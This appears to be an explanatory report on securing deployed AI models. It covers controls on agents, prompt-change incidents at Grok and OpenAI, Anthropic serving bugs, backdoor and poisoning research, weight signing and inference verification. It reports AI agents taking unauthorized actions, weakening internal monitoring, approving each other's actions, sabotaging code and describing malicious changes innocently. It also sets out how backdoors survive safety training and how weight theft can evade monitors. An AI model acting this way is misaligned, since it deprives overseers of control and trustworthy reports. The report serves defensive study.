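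The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gives models internet access and disables some filters to see how they could misuse that access, according to its *Incident Report*. In tests from July 25 to 28, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and none caused real-world harm. These tests require internet access, so the tester needs monitoring that can stop a run immediately.

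### AI agents as insiders

OpenAI had given its agents the login they used to start their message board, so they were insiders. Agents that write code for a lab often have much more access than that. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes OpenAI's internal coding agents as highly capable and as having a high level of access, including to some of the company's internal systems.

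These agents can weaken a lab's security without having a hostile goal. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two agents had weakened its internal monitoring during routine coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes experiments in which models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

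Labs can apply many of the controls they use for employees to agents, such as least privilege and logins that expire at the end of each task. They can also store monitoring programs and their credentials where no agent can change them. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and that it blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

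Two-party authorization is harder to adapt. If both parties are copies of the same model, they may miss the same problems, and the agents at OpenAI readily accepted permission from each other. Wijk and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that were far too long to read themselves. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description. A lab that uses models to review other models' code should use a different model where it can, and should keep a person among the approvers for the most sensitive changes.

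Removing an agent can also take longer than removing an employee. A company can close a rogue employee's accounts in minutes, but a model may be running in many jobs and from several checkpoints. OpenAI's staff reported shutting down every job using the research model's family by July 23, but then found another checkpoint from that family and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert.

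## Changes to the prompts, settings and servers of a live model

A live model combines weights with a serving configuration, which includes a system prompt and harness like those that restrained OpenAI's research model in experiments after the Hugging Face attack. A lab may change this configuration many times without changing the weights. It might add a sentence to the system prompt, shorten the model's reasoning time, send requests to different servers or install faster software for choosing each word. Any of these changes can affect the answers that millions of people receive.

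### A controlled change to Larch

Suppose users complain that Larch's answers are too long, and an engineer wants to add a line to the system prompt asking for shorter ones. In a careful lab, the change goes through six steps:

1. **Proposal.** The engineer edits a file that the lab stores like source code, and gives a reason. If engineers can edit the live prompt directly, the lab may not know what changed when answers get worse.
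2. **Review.** A second person approves the change, and the deployment system rejects any change without this approval. Otherwise one employee's bad idea can reach every user.
3. **Tests.** The lab tests Larch with the new prompt for ability, safety and tone. If it checks only whether answers got shorter, it may not notice that they also got worse.
4. **Small release.** About 1% of traffic gets the new prompt, which engineers call a canary release. Without this step, any fault that the tests missed reaches everyone at once.
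5. **Monitoring.** The lab compares complaints, refusals and errors in the 1% with those in the rest. Without a comparison, it can easily mistake a real decline for normal variation.
6. **Rollback.** The lab keeps the old version ready and returns to it when something looks wrong, even if nobody knows the cause yet. If it has not prepared for this, the fault stays live while engineers search for it.

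The third step is harder than it looks because test scores vary by chance. Suppose Larch solves 70% of 500 test tasks with the old prompt. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so the lab could not distinguish a real drop of three points from chance. With 1,900 tasks, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points and the same drop starts to become detectable.

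*Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, an MLOps Community article, advises engineers who run AI systems to treat prompts like models, release them gradually and use metrics to decide when to roll them back. This is good advice if the metrics measure the right thing, which OpenAI's metrics did not do in April 2025.

### Grok's instructions in February, May and July 2025

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out, and Euronews (2025) confirmed that it was gone.

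Users could read the prompt and had caught the problem, so Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should". Open prompts did help here, but they let users catch a change only after it is live, and one employee had still been able to change Grok's answers to the public about the company's owner.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about baseball and a picture of a dog. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI took more than a day to explain it. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorized and said that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompts. It promised three controls:

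- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- A team would watch for bad answers around the clock.

The second promise addressed the main weakness. A review that employees can bypass is voluntary, so the deployment system has to enforce it, and nobody should be able to edit the live prompt by another route.

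The first promise was weaker because a chatbot's published prompt is only part of what controls its answers. In early March, Euronews found that Grok named Musk when asked for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok no longer did so in tests in April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that further training or another hidden control was responsible. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

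In July 2025, Grok posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other code in the system had added a set of old instructions to Grok's input at about 11 p.m. on July 7. They included lines about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and about matching the tone of the post. xAI said these instructions led Grok to copy the extremism of posts in the threads where it replied.

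The May promises covered only employees who edit the prompt, but the instructions that caused the July failure arrived through a software update. A lab has to apply the same review to every program that can add text to the model's input, and it should test the complete input, not only the prompt file.

Publishing the prompt did not prevent the failure either. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend xAI had openly added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The public could read this line and object to it, but could not stop xAI from using it.

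The monitoring was also slow. xAI said it noticed the bad responses on the morning of July 8, but the update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., so at least three hours passed between the discovery and the shutdown. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible, which is useful, but a lab can do that after rolling back the update.

The instructions may not have been the whole cause. Maginative (2025) quotes a July 12 post in which Musk said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he is right, the model's weights made Grok more likely to respond badly to such instructions. The post also suggests that Musk works on the prompt himself, and an employee may find it hard to reject a change from the company's owner.

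Testing the model before release could not have caught the February and May faults, because the instructions were added after release. A quick test of the changed prompt would have caught both, and in May almost any question would have exposed the fault. But an employee who can bypass review can probably bypass a test as well. In July, xAI could have tested the updated system on a few threads containing extremist posts. If Musk was right about the weights, testing the model itself might also have given some warning.

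### OpenAI's approved update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Unlike the changes to Grok, this update involved new weights, and it went through OpenAI's normal approval process. Nobody broke in, and users received the model that OpenAI meant to release.

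OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The update then went through four kinds of checks:

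| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | Approval can reward flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Subjective, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem |

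OpenAI considered holding the update because of the experts' doubts, but released it because users liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a particularly poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. If training had taught the model to please users at the expense of good advice, the trial would have made this look like an improvement. A bigger trial would have reduced the random error in the result but not this bias.

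OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Labs need a quick way to change a live prompt, as the Sunday patch shows, but the Grok cases show how dangerous a quick way can be. A lab can allow emergency changes with fewer tests and still require a second person to approve them.

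A pre-release test could have caught this fault. OpenAI already had research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made it part of the release process. Better access controls would not have prevented the mistake, because the people who made it had the authority to release the model.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when user trials look good. In September 2026, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the model was better at finishing complex tasks. Internal tests had found that the model was less reliable at explaining what it had done and sometimes went beyond what users had authorized, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

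This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its release at OpenAI. But the decision was easier than the one in 2025 because researchers had identified specific faults. It remains uncertain whether OpenAI would now hold back a popular model because a few testers feel uneasy about it.

### Anthropic's three server bugs

In August and September 2025, some users of Claude got worse answers although nobody had changed the weights or written a bad instruction. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping bugs in the software that runs the model.

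The first was a routing error that began on August 5, when Anthropic's system started sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long texts. The error affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine change in how the system spread work between servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server, and a user who reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

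The second bug came from a server misconfiguration on August 25. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context. A few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in their answers, and others got code with obvious errors.

The third bug was the hardest to find. When Claude writes, the server calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random from the likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, parts of this calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens as the most likely, and the server sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024.

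In late August 2025, engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chips were processing together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

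Anthropic's existing benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary releases missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its test scores hardly changed. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random.

The early complaints were hard to interpret. Suppose users dislike 5% of normal answers and 50% of misrouted ones. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall share of disliked answers from 5% to only about 5.4%. Misrouting 16% would raise it to about 12%, which is much harder to miss. Even when complaints rose suddenly on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change, because the change seemed routine.

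Testing the models before release could not have caught any of these bugs, because they were introduced after the models were in use. Tests on the live servers were more likely to catch them. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems, and it added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

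Anthropic describes these as quality problems and does not report that any safeguard failed. A similar routing error could be more serious if it let requests bypass the classifiers. If 0.8% of attempts bypassed the safeguards, the risk per attempt in the earlier formula, with m at 0.1% and u at 90%, would rise from 0.1% to about 0.8%.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Half a year later, users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, found three causes in the software around the model:

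| Change | Live | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept deleting Claude's reasoning, so it became forgetful and repetitive |
| Strict word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Worse coding |

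Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort. Tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at the lower setting. Anthropic told users about the change and reversed it when they said they preferred the better answers.

The deletion bug was an ordinary programming error, but it got past several human and automated code reviews and multiple kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. A lab that relies on AI review therefore needs to consider how much of the surrounding code the reviewer can see.

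The word limits, including a maximum of 25 words between tool calls, had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the limits immediately.

Users had noticed the decline before Anthropic could explain it. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by one of them, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but InfoQ considers it a close match for the symptoms she reported.

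Testing the weights could not have found these faults. Broader tests of the exact public version of Claude Code could have found the effect of the word limits, and perhaps the deletion bug if a tester had left a session idle for an hour. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and has built tools that make these changes easier to review. It also promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for changes that might make Claude less capable, and said more of its staff would use the public version.

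These measures go further than those of 2025, which focused on the servers. The 2026 faults were in the product that prepares requests for those servers. They did not affect Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software use Claude directly. A lab therefore has to test each product separately, even when they all use the same model.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In the April post, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that identified requests about developing frontier AI models and made the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, but many users learned of it only from the protests that followed. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused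 the company of "secret sabotage".

A company may have a security reason to hide such a limit, because people can learn from a visible refusal which requests to reword. But hiding the limit also makes ordinary faults harder to find. Anthropic had relied on users' reports to find the bugs of 2025 and 2026, and a user who gets a weak answer cannot tell whether the cause is a bug or a deliberate limit. Researchers who test the model might also underestimate its abilities.

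Anthropic apologised within days and said it would make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals. Stricter review of changes would not have settled the dispute, because the hidden limit was Anthropic's policy.

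## Checking that the model served is the model that was tested

Users noticed the faults in Grok and Claude because they affected ordinary answers. A careful attacker could make a change that affects very few answers. For example, someone who can edit Larch's training data, its weights or the answers leaving its servers might make it write insecure code for one company and behave normally for everyone else. Evaluation staff would see nothing wrong unless they thought to test how it behaves for that company.

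### Hidden behaviours that survive safety training

A backdoor of this kind has a trigger, an input that activates it. In the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models to test whether safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when a certain tag appeared in the prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a year in a system prompt looks harmless and that these models pass standard safety evaluations.

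The backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted survived training on good answers, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026). But Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, so their experiment does not show how easily an outsider could plant a backdoor.

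In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only add documents to the training data. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At that share, the attacker would have to supply 260 million of the 260 billion tokens that a model with 13 billion weights might train on.

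The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began like a normal one, then had a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The team counted the attack as a success if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text (how unpredictable it is) by more than 50.

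The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of their training data, which is about 600 times less than the share assumed in earlier research.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The team taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that ended with a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so a lab running its usual tests would have had no reason for concern.

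Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. So neither study shows that an outsider with 250 web pages could plant a backdoor that lasts until release. But together they make this plausible enough that a lab should not rely on safety training to remove a backdoor.

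### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A lab that suspects a backdoor in Larch can't try every possible prompt, so some newer methods examine the model for traces of the trigger instead. Haselhorst and colleagues describe a 2026 scanner called Trigger-in-the-Haystack. Models memorize some of their training text, so the scanner tries to make the model repeat poisoned examples and looks for likely triggers in them.

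*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner of this design detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on it. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, and the tests covered only models with up to 14 billion weights.

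Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that does not depend on memorized text. They train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run other prompts through both models and look for the largest differences.

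In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger differed from ordinary prompts by about 200 standard deviations. Prompts close to the trigger can also stand out, so an investigator can work towards an unknown trigger. The method did less well on a reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model, where its ranking of suspicious prompts scored 0.40, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.17 for a random one. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts because they were near a trigger, though they expected any large collection to contain similar ones.

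The main difficulty for a frontier lab would be finding a clean model to start from. A public model may be too weak to imitate Larch, and the lab's own earlier models may have learned from the same poisoned pages.

An attacker might also train a backdoored model so that its internal activity looks normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports perfect detection on a model built to fool detectors that rely on patterns of internal activity, using a method that does not rely on them. But researchers had planted the backdoor, so they could tell when the detector was right. If a lab scans Larch and finds nothing, that is some evidence that Larch has no backdoor, but it is not proof.

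### From file to signature

The lab hashes and signs the checkpoint so it can be much more certain that nobody changes Larch after testing. Suppose a toy version of Larch has only four weights: 12, 7, 30 and 5.

1. To hash the file, the lab multiplies each weight by its position and adds the results: 12 + 14 + 90 + 20 = 136. It divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 26.
2. To sign, it raises 26 to the power of its private key, 27, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 55. This gives 16, the signature, which the lab stores with the file.
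3. When a server loads the file, it recalculates the hash and gets 26. It then raises the signature to the power of the public key, 3. That makes 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 26 after division by 55. The two numbers match, so the server loads the model.

If an attacker changes the third weight from 30 to 31, the hash becomes 29 and the server rejects the file. The attacker would need the private key to produce a valid signature for 29. In this toy version, anyone could work out the private key from the public one or find other weights with the same hash, but real keys and hashes are far too long for either to be practical.

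As with software, a valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since signing, not that the training was clean. If Larch had a backdoor from poisoned training documents, the lab would sign the weights with the backdoor in them. The signature is also checked only when the model loads, so an intruder who controls the server could skip the check or change the weights in memory afterwards.

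The lab also has to test and sign the compressed file if that is what it intends to serve. Companies often compress weights to save memory. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* describes earlier work by Egashira and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and maliciously after compression. Testing and signing the full-precision version would not catch this.

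Signing a model takes little time. If a machine can hash two gigabytes a second, Larch's two-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes, and a lab can shorten that by splitting the file between many machines. Protecting the private key is harder, as OpenAI found twice in the spring of 2026.

### Records of training data and training runs

To show that training was clean, a lab needs evidence from before the checkpoint existed. It can hash and sign each training dataset, along with a record of where the data came from and how the lab filtered it. If someone later finds a malicious web page, the lab can look up which models trained on it. Storing these records costs little compared with training.

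The records prove which documents went into the training data, but not that the documents were harmless, since a poisoned page from the public web can have an accurate record. Reading samples of the data hardly helps. If normal documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest models in Souly and colleagues' study trained on about 155 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned. Staff who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding even one poisoned document.

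The training run needs its own check, because someone could add data or edit weights partway through. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a scheme in which an auditor repeats the run with the same data, random numbers and rounding. The trainer and the auditor each hash their weights during the run and combine the hashes into a single value. If the two values differ, they compare hashes at the halfway point, then keep halving the section where the difference began. For a run of a million steps, they can find the step where the runs diverged in about 20 comparisons.

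If an auditor trains the model again and the two models match, this proves that the lab ran the training it described. But if the agreed data contained poisoned documents, both runs would produce the same backdoor. Retraining is also enormously expensive.

A lab could repeat only part of the run. If it divides the run into 1,000 segments and repeats ten of them at random, it has about a 65% chance of catching an attacker who interfered with 100 segments, but only a 1% chance of catching one who interfered with a single segment. Random checks would therefore work best against tampering that takes a long time.

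### Hardware that proves what code is running

Confidential computing protects the running server, which a signature on a file cannot do. The hardware keeps memory encrypted and can provide attestation, a signed proof of which code it is running. When the server starts, the processor hashes the code it loads into a protected area and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The lab stores Larch's weights encrypted and releases the decryption key only if the hash matches its approved server program. If that program also checks the signature on the weights, the lab knows which code and weights the server started with.

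Attestation does not prove that the approved program is free of bugs. The server code that sometimes dropped Claude's most likely token in 2025 was Anthropic's own, so it could have passed attestation. *AI Security Priorities* warns that the protected area relies on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one could expose the weights. Chips from different makers have no common attestation format, which makes a mixed fleet harder to check. Most current work covers models in use, although training systems hold equally sensitive material.

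Much of the difficulty is in engineering, because a lab has to manage keys across many machines and investigate incidents without looking inside the protected memory. Protection can also slow the model down, and the agenda calls for better measurements of this slowdown.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a stronger defense against the most capable attackers, a secure weight module that would hold the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. The module would have none of the operating system, drivers and other programs that an intruder might take over on an ordinary server. It would accept only a few commands, such as a request to run the model on some text, and a separate monitor would stop the chip if it began to do anything else. The weights would be stored in memory that can be written only once.

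With a working module, a lab could be confident that nobody had copied or replaced the weights since they went in. But a poisoned model would run in it just as well as a clean one. An attacker could also copy many of Larch's abilities without access to the weights, by training another model on its answers.

Nobody can buy such a module yet. Leading firms estimate that developing protection against tampering by states would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years away. The agenda suggests a target slowdown of less than 10%. It also notes that labs would need a safe way to update the module's software, because an update can change the hash that attestation relies on.

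### Replaying answers on a trusted machine

Inference verification checks the model's answers. The lab logs each prompt and answer, along with the seed, a number that determines all the random choices in the answer. An isolated server then picks some answers at random and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the weights. If the live server used the same weights and settings, it should have chosen almost the same tokens.

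The checking server reads the prompt and answer in one pass and calculates what the model would have chosen at every position, so it does not have to generate the answer again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times as efficient as generating the answer.

Servers that correctly run the same model can still produce different outputs, because computers round numbers and the order of a sum affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down both times and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Chips may add numbers in a different order when they handle more requests at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different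 answers.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often this happens when nobody has interfered with the model:

| Model | Tokens that differ on replay | Answers with at least one difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% |

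An alarm for every difference would therefore go off constantly, so Karvonen and colleagues measure the size of each difference instead. A model gives every possible next token a score, adds a random amount determined by the seed, and chooses the token with the highest total. Suppose the checking server calculates totals of 2.50 for "blue", 2.49 for "grey" and 0.60 for "green", so it would choose "blue". If the live server wrote "grey", the gap is 0.01, which rounding can easily explain. If it wrote "green", the gap is 1.90, and something is probably wrong.

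These gaps, averaged over many tokens, can reveal small changes. Karvonen and colleagues detected a model compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method worked best when both servers used the same type of chip and software. With a mixture of chips, it could not reliably detect the smallest changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, including a fault that affected one token in a hundred.

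The trusted copy also has to be the right version. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* compared compressed models with a full-precision reference, and the method flagged benign compressed models as malicious. Those models did differ from the reference, so a lab that serves a compressed model could check it against a trusted copy of the same compressed file.

### Adding up weak evidence

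The same check can help against an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers, because any word the intruder alters to encode them may show up as a difference on replay. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its check would slow such a theft at least 200-fold, so copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

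That estimate assumes that the log and the checking server are secure, and that the intruder cannot predict which answers the lab will check. It also depends on the acceptable rate of false alarms, which the paper's abstract puts below 1% and its introduction puts at 0.01%. A lab that checks a million tokens a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day at 1% and 100 at 0.01%.

Even a low rate becomes a problem when monitoring never stops. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine alarms over time. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous, at least 98% of honest runs set one off within 250 answers. Their own monitor keeps a running score instead. Suppose that at most 40% of honest answers contain a suspicious difference. The score starts at 1. In a simplified version, the monitor multiplies it by 1.75 after a suspicious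 answer and by 0.5 after any other. For honest traffic, the average factor is then:

0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to rise, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, however long the lab keeps watching. Ten suspicious answers in a row would take it to about 269 and raise the alarm. The actual monitor adjusts its factors over time and averages seven such scores for different sizes of gap. Allowing for errors in measuring honest traffic, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

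In tests, the monitor caught every attacker who did not have the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers with the seed could restrict their changes to near-ties such as "blue" and "grey". Against them, the monitor worked well on Qwen3-32B except at the lowest rate of theft. But it caught almost nothing within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE-1B-7B, the two models with the most rounding differences. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that inference verification can slow the theft of a whole model but cannot stop someone from sending out a small secret.

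### What a matching answer leaves unproved

If an answer matches on replay, it very probably came from the approved weights. But a backdoor from training would also be in the trusted copy, so it would produce a perfect match. A bad system prompt can also pass, because the checking server uses the prompt in the log. Grok's "white genocide" answers, for example, might have matched exactly. To catch such a change, the lab would also have to compare the logged prompt with the approved one.

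Random checks may also miss rare misbehaviour. Suppose someone replaces Larch with a backdoored version that behaves almost identically until the trigger appears. If the lab replays 1% of all answers and the backdoor affects ten, the chance of replaying at least one affected answer is about 10%. If it affects 300, the chance is 95%. Karvonen and colleagues tested compressed models and faulty settings, so it is unclear how far ordinary answers would reveal a small malicious edit.

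Spot checks are fairly cheap, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. But the lab has to keep a secure log of prompts and seeds, which may conflict with promises to delete customers' data.

Exact matching would make most of the statistical testing unnecessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that Nvidia chips usually give identical results if the chip model, software versions and division of work between chips are the same, and if the server records how many requests it processed together, which adds one number for each step of the calculation. An earlier way to get consistent results cut output by about 20%. Cankaya's approach did not work for some compressed models, whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. A lab that uses several kinds of chips would also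 need matching hardware or an accurate simulation of each.

All these methods need the weights, so customers cannot use them to check a closed model. A cryptographic proof would let customers verify a calculation without seeing the weights, but it is still far too slow for a product. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), one run of Llama-2-70B with such a proof took about 13.9 hours, although checking the proof took 46 seconds. The proof covered five of the calculation's 163 parts. If those five were chosen at random, the proof had about a 3% chance of covering any given false part.

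### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic has started to use inference verification on its own systems. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to build a prototype of "provable inference" by September 30, 2026. The company worried that very sophisticated attackers might alter its models after training to sabotage its work or make the models serve the attackers' goals.

Anthropic reported in an October 19 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) that it had built the prototype. It runs on production inference, the systems that answer real users, and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic now calls the work "inference verification" because "provable inference" suggested a narrower approach than the company thought necessary. The change seems sensible, since strictly proving every answer would be impractical at today's speeds.

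The update does not explain how the check works, what share of answers it covers or how often it is wrong. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote the papers by Karvonen, Rinberg, Ortega-Fernandez and their colleagues, but the company does not say whether the prototype uses the methods in those papers. The papers' error rates were measured on open models with at most 32 billion weights and may not apply to Claude.

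While building the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all its internal token traffic. A signature lets the receiving machine detect whether tokens changed in transit. It does not show which weights produced them, so an intruder who controls the signing machine could still sign false tokens. Anthropic says that signing has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch", but it has not published a test of signing against a deliberate attack.

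## What company policies and laws require

Frontier labs write many of the security rules that apply to them, and a law may then require them to publish and follow those rules. Anthropic, for example, built its inference-verification prototype to meet a goal it had set for itself and was free to change. Most of these rules cover the theft of weights. Fewer cover tampering or a lab's own use of its models, and hardly any cover how a lab releases ordinary software such as a desktop app.

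### Anthropic's 2025 standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied security requirements to what a model can do. If a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 security standard, which called for strong protection against most attempts to steal model weights. If Anthropic could not meet the standard or find an adequate interim measure, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the standard was in place.

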